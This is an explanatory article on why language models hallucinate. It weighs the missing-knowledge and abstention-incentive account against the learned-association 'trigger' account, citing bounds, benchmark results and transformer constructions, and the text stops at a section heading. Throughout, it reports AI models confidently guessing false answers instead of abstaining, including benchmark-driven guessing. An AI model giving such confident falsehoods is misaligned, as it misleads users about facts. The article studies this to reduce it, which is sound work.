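# Whether language models hallucinate because of trigger patterns in the input or because they are uncertain about facts

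## The two explanations and the terms they need

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. People use it to answer questions, summarise documents or hold a conversation. Sometimes it produces fluent but false output, usually called a hallucination. For example, it may give the wrong birthplace for a person, cite a court case that never took place, or change a name while summarising a paragraph that contains the right one. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model lacks the fact and guesses. The other is that part of the input, called a trigger, leads the model to a false answer through an association it learned in training. The cause affects how errors can be detected, because a guess should leave signs of uncertainty, while an answer produced by a strong association may leave none.

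### How a model comes to write anything

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are often a single token and rarer ones split: in an example that Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, work through, the name "Elton" is two tokens, "El" and "ton". Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If f(s, y) is the score of token y after the text s, then

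p(y | s) = exp f(s, y) / Σ exp f(s, y′),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one.

The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token. It adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the token that came next in the training text tends to get a high probability. A document of t tokens supplies t − 1 of these predictions. Pretraining doesn't check whether sentences are true. A true sentence gets a higher probability than a false one only to the extent that people write it more often or it fits better with the other things they write. A second stage, post-training, refines the model, often to reduce falsehoods.

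The program writes by sampling, which means it draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. In the limiting case, called greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can give a true answer on one run and a false one on the next. Greedy decoding hides this variation because it gives the same answer every time, even when the top token is only slightly more likely than the next.

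The distribution is never empty, so the model always has something to write, but it can still abstain. To abstain is to decline to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial refusals followed by a guess. It also includes refusals on ethical grounds, which have no bearing on false answers about birthplaces. The model generates "I don't know" token by token, just as it generates "Portland", and tends to write it only where training has made it the more likely string.

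### False about the world, or false to the prompt

A hallucination is a fluent model output that is false or that contradicts the material the model was given. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response". The first definition has two parts because the term's meaning has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. The term came to include factual errors later, with more capable models. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls errors about the world factuality hallucinations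 and departures from the prompt faithfulness hallucinations.

An answer can be true of the world and still contradict the prompt. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. They argue that calling an answer a hallucination therefore presupposes a reference world and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict.

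This distinction matters to the dispute about causes. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of a user who asks for a summary of a passage about "my friend Hill" and gets one about Lucas. A missing fact cannot be the reason, since the name was in the prompt. Almost by definition, then, errors that contradict the prompt favour explanations other than ignorance, such as association. A researcher who collects mainly these errors learns little about how often ignorance produces errors about the world. Some cases fall between the two kinds of error. Sun and colleagues discuss a text that describes a singer as born in New York, which the model continues by naming him as Elton John. The name contradicts the text, but recognising the contradiction requires knowing that Elton John comes from somewhere else.

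Definitions of hallucination also differ on borderline cases. Zhang and colleagues count unverifiable statements as hallucinations, whereas Liu and colleagues would only label them "unknown". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call for a stricter definition that includes only confident errors. Under that definition, "I am not sure, but maybe Portland" would be a wrong answer but not a hallucination. A plain "I don't know" is not a hallucination under any of these definitions.

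### Brenda Johnston and Barack Obama

Suppose a language model has learned nothing about anyone named Brenda Johnston, yet completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". Suppose it also completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", when the right answer is Honolulu. Both examples come from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study of models' internal states, which uses them as illustrations, not as recorded outputs.

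The Johnston sentence suits the missing-facts explanation, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest version of it. A private person's birthplace is an arbitrary fact that a model cannot work out from anything else it could learn about language or the world, so the model lacks it unless the training text taught it. The model does have a lot of information about form: the sentence calls for a city, the name looks English, and many people in the training text come from Portland. A model that fits its training text well will therefore put its probability on plausible cities, most of them wrong, even if the training text contains no false sentences.

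Post-training could in principle teach the model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with one chance in fifty of being right then has an expected score of 0.02, while abstaining scores zero, so developers who tune their models to these tests teach them to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, attributes hallucinations to both next-word prediction and the scoring of the tests.

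Uncertainty poorly explains why a model would say Obama was born in Chicago, because the web holds an enormous amount of writing about him, including his birthplace. But he built his career in Chicago, so the two names often appear together, and a model that has learned this association can produce "Chicago" whenever a sentence about Obama calls for a city. The same association gives a correct answer when the sentence is about where he taught law.

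Sun and colleagues offer the most ambitious version of this idea. Most long sequences of tokens in the training text occur only once, so a model cannot store a continuation for each of them. It has to rely on what usually goes with parts of the input, which can be tokens that are not next to each other. A false answer appears when the associations that lead to it outweigh those that lead to the true one. A trigger is a set of tokens from the input, in their original order, whose presence raises the probability of a particular false output. In the Obama sentence, the obvious candidate is his name, perhaps together with "city".

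The trigger explanation also covers cases where the model doesn't know a fact. When a fact is very rare, no part of the input is strongly associated with either the true or the false answer, so the answer depends on chance. This makes the explanation very general, but in these cases there is no trigger to find, and the trigger explanation only restates the missing-facts explanation.

### Three questions about one false answer

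A good part of the disagreement comes from running together three questions that any false answer raises:

1. Why does the model not produce the true answer?
2. Why does it answer at all, instead of abstaining?
3. Why does it give this false answer and not another?

In the Brenda Johnston example, missing knowledge fully explains why the model does not give the true city, but not why it names a city at all, since it could have declined to answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. The theory therefore needs a separate argument about scoring. Missing knowledge also does not explain why the model names Portland rather than Cleveland. Portland may be common in sentences of this kind, or the choice may be chance, with Cleveland coming up on the next sample.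 Alternatively, "Johnston" may be associated with Oregon in the training text, in which case a trigger, probably a weak one, affects the answer even though the model does not know the fact.

The pairing of Obama with Chicago explains very well why the false answer is Chicago and not Denver. The answer alone doesn't show whether the pairing also explains why the model didn't say "Honolulu". If the model says "Honolulu" when the question is reworded, it had the fact, but a stronger association overrode it. If no wording produces "Honolulu", the model lacks the fact, just as it lacks Johnston's, and the association only filled the gap.

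The association account, as it stands, explains little about abstaining. Sun and colleagues compare the pull of the false answer with the pull of the true one and leave out "I don't know". One could add it and argue that a strong pull toward Chicago leaves little probability for anything else, but that would still not explain why a model with no strong pull in any direction names a city. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the choice between answering and abstaining in its own right. It frames hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, in which the model answers even though its internal state carries signs that the question is unanswerable. This framing is compatible with any view about triggers.

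The wording of the two examples also makes a model less likely to abstain. Both are unfinished sentences, and people who write "was born in the city of" seldom go on to say that they don't know. Asking a direct question would at least partly remove this effect.

So the explanations need not be incompatible for every false answer, but they differ on what would have prevented one. Telling the model the right city would probably help with both sentences, so it does little to distinguish them, and rewording the prompt is more informative. If the fact is missing, no rewording will bring out the true answer except by luck. Removing a trigger that caused a false answer, however, should make that answer much rarer, whatever else the prompt contains.

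### Missing knowledge and output uncertainty

A fact is missing from a model when none of the tests that researchers apply gets the model to state it correctly. The tests might be paraphrases of the question, different instructions or repeated sampling. The definition depends on the tests because nobody can inspect a model and list what it has learned. As Kim and colleagues point out, adding tests can move a fact from missing to present but never back, so a count of missing facts is an upper bound.

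Researchers must choose how strictly to define knowing a fact. Kim and colleagues count a fact as accessible if the model correctly answers at least one variant of the question. This rule can credit a lucky guess, especially on questions with few possible answers. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) treat knowledge as a spectrum and use a stricter rule. They take one greedy answer and five sampled ones, and count the fact as known if all six are right and as unknown if none is. This leaves facts in the middle of the spectrum unlabeled.

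Output uncertainty is something else: the spread of the model's probability over different answers. ("Honolulu" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are one answer in two wordings.) A common measure is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each answer. A model that puts 0.95 on one city and 0.05 on another has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. One that spreads its probability evenly over fifty cities has about 5.6 bits. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

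A model can therefore be confident about a fact it never learned. If it never learned where Obama was born but strongly associates him with Chicago, it may give "Chicago" a probability of 0.95, and its low entropy will make it look like a model that knows the fact. A model that has learned the fact can still be uncertain. If it puts 0.5 on "Honolulu", 0.4 on "Chicago" and the rest elsewhere, greedy decoding will give the right answer every time, while plain sampling will give "Chicago" in about four runs out of ten.

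The Brenda Johnston example can be confusing because ignorance and a wide spread are likely to occur together in it, and a phrase like "the model is uncertain about the fact" can shift from one meaning to the other unnoticed. A researcher who treats high entropy as ignorance, or low entropy as knowledge, has already assumed part of what is in dispute.

The word "confident" can also mislead. Kim and colleagues apply it to the text, calling an answer confident if it contains no explicit expression of doubt. But a model can write "Portland" without hedging while its probability is spread over fifty cities, and a reader who sees only the sampled word can't tell that it was.

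## How missing facts lead to false answers

The missing-facts explanation is based on a mathematical lower bound on how often a model that fits its training text well must state certain kinds of falsehoods. The bound does not depend on how the model works inside. Kalai and colleagues introduce the problem with an example from May 2025, when they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

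### Facts that no pattern predicts

A birthday, like a private person's birthplace, is an arbitrary fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* contrasts such facts with systematic ones like 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Much of what people write is arbitrary, such as the paper's example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this sort will nearly always write something false.

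In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which goes back to Alan Turing, for estimating how many such facts a model has never seen. Suppose that a training text consists of 1,000 documents, each stating one person's birthday, and that 200 of them state a birthday that no other document states. Someone who had read all the documents but one would find the last one's birthday new only if it were among those 200. A new document is in nearly the same position as that last one, so about 20% of new documents will state a birthday that the training text lacks.

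This share is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. It is a fraction of documents rather than people. If the other 800 documents cover 100 celebrities, with eight documents each, then two thirds of the 300 people in the text appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20% (200 of 1,000 documents).

Collecting more training text does not necessarily lower the share of facts that appear exactly once. When a few facts are very common and many are rare, that share often stays roughly constant as the data grow. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can leave a repeated fact with only one appearance.

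### A lower bound for calibrated models

The singleton rate describes the training text. To relate it to a model's errors, Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, the condition applies to whole statements rather than tokens. The statements that the model generates with some probability z should also have, on average, probability z in the text that people write. This requirement is weak, because a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability meets it without having learned anything.

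On this argument, a singleton rate of 20% implies that about 20% of new true statements will be missing from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements absent from that text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

A model could avoid this by only repeating statements from its training text. It would then never state a falsehood, but it would put all its probability on statements that make up only 80% of what people go on to write. Its miscalibration would be about 0.2, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text,

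hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300e^(−s) − 6.2/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, and s measures how rare facts are among plausible statements, which include at least e^s falsehoods for every fact. To compute miscalibration, one groups statements to which the model assigns similar probabilities, averages their true probabilities within each group, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities.

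Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, miscalibration is 0.03, there are a million falsehoods per fact, and the training text has a million documents. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.0062, so at least 16% of the statements the model generates are false. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. This exceeds any realistic singleton rate, so at this level of confidence the bound is below zero and uninformative. The bound is more informative for statements about lunches or citations, which combine many details and so allow far more falsehoods per fact.

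The proof also assumes that the training documents are independent, that each contains at most one arbitrary statement, and that every statement is true. Its most demanding assumption is that, once the training text is known, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails when people have regular habits. A model that learns where someone usually eats can guess next Tuesday's restaurant better than chance, and may hallucinate less than the bound predicts. Kalai and Vempala also describe an artificial model that is very nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, so no general argument of this kind could give a much higher bound.

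### From generating statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues later derived a more general bound by comparing two tasks. In one, a model generates a statement. In the other, it only has to judge whether a given statement is valid. The test for the second task is half valid statements, drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and half errors, chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then

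error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration, namely the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of two arises in both ways of failing the test. One way is to accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates the ones it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, so they count at least twice as much among the errors it writes. The other way is to reject true statements because the model gives them too little probability. If the true statements it rejects make up 20% of real text, they make up 10% of the test. When δ is small, the model also places about 20% of its own probability below the threshold. True statements can take up only a little of that, since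 each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

When the training text lacks some people's birthdays, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each date 1/365. This is just below the 1/364 cutoff for accepting a date, so the model rejects them all. It therefore misjudges every true birthday, which is half of the test items about these people. If they account for 20% of the questions, the model misclassifies 10% of the test items and answers about 20% of the questions falsely.

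The paper turns this into a new bound based on the singleton rate. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. With 100 million examples the third is 0.015. If the singleton rate is 0.20 and δ is 0.02, the model gives a false date for at least 16% of questions, so this bound covers the case that the earlier one missed. It weights the questions by how often they occur in the training text, which means that a celebrity's birthday counts for more than a private person's.

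The new bound also allows for prompts and for training text that contains "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue in the *Nature* version that even many examples of abstention in the training text would not solve the problem. A model that fits its training text well abstains about as often as the people who wrote it. Those people abstained when they lacked a fact themselves, so their abstentions give little information about which facts the model lacks.

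The bounds apply to base models, which have only been pretrained. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce this penalty, so a sufficiently flexible model should end up with a small δ. Published measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Post-training can therefore reduce the error rate below the bound. For example, a database of questions and answers that responds "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text.

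### Models too weak to fit the pattern

The theory also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, which can be found by counting, without having read it anywhere. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to the model receiving the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters.

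Their formal example is the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The last two words are identical in both, so the model must treat them alike. If the best possible classifier of a given type misjudges a fraction opt of the test, and each question has C possible answers with exactly one correct, then

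error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt.

Here C is 2 and opt is ½, so a trigram model gets at least half of these sentences wrong, no matter how much text it trains on.

This second source of error fits the uncertainty account only in part. The trigram model is uncertain, since it can do no better than an even split between "her" and "his". But no fact is missing, because the word "She" is in the prompt. The model fails because it relies on one part of the input and ignores another, which is close to what the association account describes. Errors in letter counting also don't come from a gap in the training text, because a different model with presumably similar training text counts letters well.

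Invented citations are harder to explain by rarity. Authors publicise their work, so book and article titles tend to appear in several places and should have a low singleton rate, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is less reliable than a database of the same titles. If so, the model failed to retain facts that were in its training text, which anyone testing it would still see as missing knowledge. But if errors can be attributed to either rare facts or weak models, the theory can fit almost any error, and only the part about rarity can be tested by counting how often facts appear in the training text.

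### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that lacks a fact can still abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-trained models guess instead because they are graded right or wrong, so even a guess with a 20% chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. A penalty for errors can reverse this. If each wrong answer loses one point, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining is better. More generally, with a penalty of L points, guessing is better only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one, 75% for three and 90% for nine. With no penalty, guessing is always better, whatever the model believes about the answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but possibly less than it gives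 an answer with factual errors.

For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how their answers would be scored. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6% of the questions, wrong on 76.8% and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on 63.2%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

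Both models were then told to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini now answered almost every question, and was right on 21.8% of them and wrong on 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it had given before, so it had mostly abstained where it lacked the fact. Its rate of false answers rose from 21% to 77%, although its knowledge did not change between the two runs. This is strong evidence that missing the true answer and failing to abstain have separate causes.

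In February 2026, they ran the same questions on four frontier models, again without stating the scoring rule. The shares in the table can be calculated from the published scores, because the score with a one-point penalty is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
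| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The last column shows how often a model gave a false answer, rather than abstaining, when it didn't give the right one. Three of the four models almost never abstained in those cases. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest accuracy, abstained about half the time. Newer models have since replaced all four. The website Live in the Future reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on a different knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. The two figures can't both be shares of all questions. If the 86% is a share of the questions GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, the model gave false answers to about 37% of all questions.

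Scores improved when Kalai and colleagues stated in the prompt that abstaining would earn half the credit of a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors. With that penalty applied, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the prompt offered 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero under those penalties, worse than if they had never answered. A model that responded only to incentives and had a good estimate of its chance of being right would have abstained often enough to avoid a negative score. Some of these false answers must therefore come from poor estimates or from a failure to use the estimates the models have.

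Changing the incentives during training can also help prevent false answers, at least on a small scale. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model earns some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

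Both results show that incentives can change how often a model abstains, but they do not show that leaderboards are why today's models guess. That would be true only if developers tuned their models to raise accuracy scores. Kalai and colleagues consider this tuning obvious from how the industry selects models, but they do not measure it. Developers can also resist any such pressure, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which gives up accuracy in exchange for far fewer errors.

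### Experiments that control how rare facts are

Counting how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training text is difficult, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, constructed their own. They took true records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and repeated each record a random number of times. By changing the distribution of the repeats, they could set the singleton rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. They then trained simple models on 10,000 records at a time, had each model generate 10,000 new ones, and counted how many were false.

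As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts this upward trend. Without the calibration term, the bound would require the hallucination rate to be at least the singleton rate, and so to reach 100% when the singleton rate did. Miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate, and if the theorem's assumptions hold, it must have reached about one half.

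Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on short biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts were singletons. They tested the calibration term separately by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about those examples. This reduced hallucinations by up to 40% while maintaining accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. A theory that linked errors only to rare facts would not have predicted that worsening calibration would help.

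However, the film experiment is better evidence about the number of errors than about the cause of each one. It used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, so they chose the genre from the director and the year from the genre. Their false records therefore combined pairs that had each occurred in training, such as a real director with the genre of one of his other films, and that genre with the year of someone else's film. These errors came from learned associations and from the models' inability to check the whole record. The error rate can track how rare the facts are even when learned associations produce every error.

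The study appeared in PNAS in February 2026, and the *Nature* version of the theory cites it as largely corroborating the predicted relationship. This support is not entirely independent, because the study's listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

### What the bounds leave open

Both bounds give a minimum error rate but don't predict which errors a model will make. In the theory, all wrong dates for an unknown birthday are interchangeable. A model that answered "1 January" for every unknown birthday would be wrong just as often as one that picked dates at random, although it would appear far more certain. In practice, the prompt also affects which error a model makes. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian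 Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers are wrong because of the missing fact, but the four letters in the prompt explain much about which wrong answers the chatbots gave.

Some false answers are also too stable to be random guesses. In the SimpleQA experiment, the authors tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, at a cost of seven points of accuracy. Most of its errors therefore did not survive a second attempt, which is what one would expect from guessing. But on 14% of the questions it gave a false answer and judged its other answer to be consistent with it. When there are many possible answers, independent guesses would rarely agree that often. Something must favour one particular falsehood, whether a common default or an association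 with the wording of the question. (More elaborate comparisons of repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, build on the same idea.)

The theory also does not require errors about well-known facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why pretraining should cause a model to hallucinate facts that tend to appear more than once in its training text. They also find no such reason for a model to write summaries that contradict the source document, since a program could check one against the other. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, as the theory would suggest. But they can err about popular subjects, as in the example of Obama and Chicago. The singleton rate for facts of that kind is close to zero, so the bound is compatible with a model that never makes such mistakes.

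## How learned associations lead to false answers

At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Sun and colleagues presented a theory meant to explain which false answer a model gives and why it can be wrong even about famous people. They treat a prompt as a large collection of overlapping fragments, each of which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely.

### Measuring an association

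A subsequence of a text is one or more of its tokens, kept in their original order but not necessarily adjacent. "Singer New York" is a subsequence of "The successful singer was born in New York", but "York singer" is not, because it reverses the order. A text of ten different tokens has 1,023 subsequences, and a text of twenty has more than a million.

Association strength, written Ψ, measures how much likelier an output becomes when a given subsequence is in the prompt. For an output õ and a subsequence s̃,

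Ψ(õ, s̃) = log [ P(õ in the output | s̃ in the prompt) / P(õ in the output) ],

where both probabilities are averages over the prompts that people really write. Suppose that a model writes "Elton John" in one of every 10,000 answers, but in one of every 50 when the prompt contains "Lion" and, somewhere after it, "King". The ratio is 200, and Ψ is its natural logarithm, about 5.3. If the subsequence made no difference, Ψ would be zero. For this output it can never exceed 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000, because no probability exceeds one.

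Ψ measures correlation. People who type "Lion King" often ask about the film's songs, so a word like "soundtrack" may account for part of that factor of 200. Calculating Ψ exactly would require listing every possible prompt, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from artificially altered prompts when they search for triggers.

### Adding associations together

Their main example uses Olmo-7B, a model whose training text is public. Given a text that begins "The successful singer was born in New York", the model names the singer as Elton John. When the name so far is "El", a correct continuation would be "vis Crespo", since the singer Elvis Crespo was born in New York. The model instead produces "ton John", based on "successful singer" and "El" rather than the birthplace. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes "ton John" even more likely.

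This reasoning is backwards, because Elton John wrote songs for *The Lion King* and is therefore one of the singers least likely to have missed it. His name is still a sensible prediction of text, since people who mention a singer and that film together usually mean him, and pretraining rewards that prediction.

A prompt contains many subsequences at once, and Sun and colleagues combine their effects by addition:

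log P(õ | s) = log P(õ) + Σ Ψ(õ, s̃),

where the sum runs over all subsequences s̃ of the prompt s, and P(õ) is the base rate, which is how often the output appears across all prompts. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. If the base rate is one in 10,000, and two associations multiply it by 20 and by 10, the output has a probability of 2%.

The proof uses Bayes' rule to express the probability of the output given the fragments in terms of the probability of the fragments given the output. It then assumes that the fragments occur independently, both in prompts generally and in prompts that lead to this output. Under these assumptions, the joint probability splits into one factor per fragment, and the logarithm of each factor is that fragment's Ψ.

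Either "ton John" or "vis Crespo" could fill the same place in the text. If they had equal base rates, the model would write the false name whenever its associations added up to more than those of the true one. Sun and colleagues assume equal base rates for simplicity, and they simplify again by comparing only the strongest trigger on each side. The first simplification leaves out a good deal, because Elton John is far more famous than Elvis Crespo. If a model writes Elton John's name 100 times as often, the associations of "vis Crespo" have to add up to 4.6 more than those of "ton John" for the two to be equally likely. So a model can give a false answer that has the weaker associations merely because it writes that answer often, and in that case no fragment of the prompt caused the error.

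The independence assumption is a more serious problem, because a subsequence is never independent of its own parts. Any prompt that contains "Lion King" also contains "Lion" and "King". If "Lion" multiplies the probability of "Elton John" by 20 and "King" multiplies it by 10, the two words together account for the whole factor of 200. But the pair is also a subsequence with its own Ψ, so the formula counts the same effect twice. The three Ψ values add up to 10.6. Adding the logarithm of the base rate, −9.2, gives 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 4, which is impossible.

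Sun and colleagues offer the formula as an intuitive picture rather than a rigorous result, and point out that most subsequences have a negligible association with any given output. Dropping the negligible ones doesn't remove the double counting, because the parts of a strong trigger are often strongly associated with the output too. The formula is a reasonable guide to whether a fragment makes an answer more or less likely, but it can't be used to calculate the answer's probability.

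### How a transformer could store associations

A transformer represents each position in a text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to the vector, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer can use these two steps to recognise any chosen set of subsequences and represent each with its own direction in the vector space.

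The proof builds such a network by hand. In the first layer, one attention head looks back for the first token of a pair whenever the second token is at the current position, while another head copies the current token. A neuron adds the two signals, each worth about one, and subtracts one. It therefore stays near zero unless both tokens are present in the right order. The next layer joins pairs into groups of up to four in the same way, and the one after that reaches eight, so three layers are enough for the five-token subsequence "sin", "ger", "New", "York", "El". The vector at a position t then becomes a weighted sum,

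φₜ = Σ μ(s̃) φ(s̃),

over the stored subsequences that end there, where φ(s̃) is the direction for a subsequence and μ(s̃) a positive weight.

For the sum to be useful, the directions must not interfere with each other. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are exactly perpendicular. If a small overlap ε is tolerable, the number grows roughly as exp(dε²/2), so a modest increase in dimensions makes room for enormously more subsequences. In the last layer, the score of a possible next token y is

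f(s, y) = Σ ω(s̃) Ψ̂(y, s̃).

Here Ψ̂ measures how far the model's learned weights turn the direction for s̃ towards the direction for y, and ω(s̃) is a scaling factor that depends on attention. Each recognised fragment contributes to the score separately, much as in the additive formula.

The number of neurons limits this construction more than the number of directions does. It needs at least one neuron for every stored subsequence, and a twenty-token prompt has more than a million subsequences. A real model could store only a tiny fraction of them, and the theorem does not specify which. The theorem proves that some setting of the weights would work this way, but it does not show whether training ever finds that setting.

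Sun and colleagues also take the nearly perpendicular directions as support for the independence assumption in their additive formula. But perpendicular directions do not establish statistical independence. A model could give "New" and "York" perpendicular directions even though the two words often occur together in text. The proof also does not show that Ψ̂, a product of vectors and weights, equals Ψ, a ratio of probabilities across prompts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the two differ in form and argue only that they express the same idea.

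### Why training favours frequent associations

According to Sun and colleagues, a model would need a number of parameters proportional to the number of training examples to bring its training error close to zero on text without duplicates. Olmo-7B has about 7 billion parameters and trained on roughly 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. It therefore has to use its parameters sparingly, and the theory's account of training describes where it does so.

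Training adjusts the parameters by following a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error fastest. Sun and colleagues split the gradient into parts, one for each pairing of a subsequence with a next token, and show that the size of each part is at most

constant × (size of the weights) × P(s̃) × | model's average P(y) − true share of y |.

P(s̃) is the share of training examples that contain the subsequence. The last factor is the difference between the average probability the model gives y in those examples and the share of them in which y comes next.

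Suppose one subsequence occurs in one of every 1,000 examples and the model's estimate is off by 0.01. The last two factors multiply to 0.00001. Another subsequence occurs in one of every 100 million examples, and the model's estimate is off by 0.9, close to the maximum possible error. The product is 0.000000009. The limit on the correction is about 1,100 times higher for the first association, even though the model's estimate there is already nearly right.

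This plausibly explains the Elton John error. The fragment "successful singer" occurs often, so the model learns which names usually follow it. The longer fragment that includes "born in New York" is rarer and corrects the model's prediction only slightly. A model can match the training text on average for every common fragment and still be wrong about a particular prompt.

The result is an upper bound, so it proves that rare associations get weak corrections but not that common ones get strong ones. It also assumes a simplified form of attention and training examples that all have the same length and end in the same token. Part of the conclusion, that models learn rare facts badly, is also part of the missing-facts explanation. The association theory adds the idea that, in place of the missing fact, models produce whatever usually follows the more common fragments of the same prompt.

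### A rival explanation or a common language

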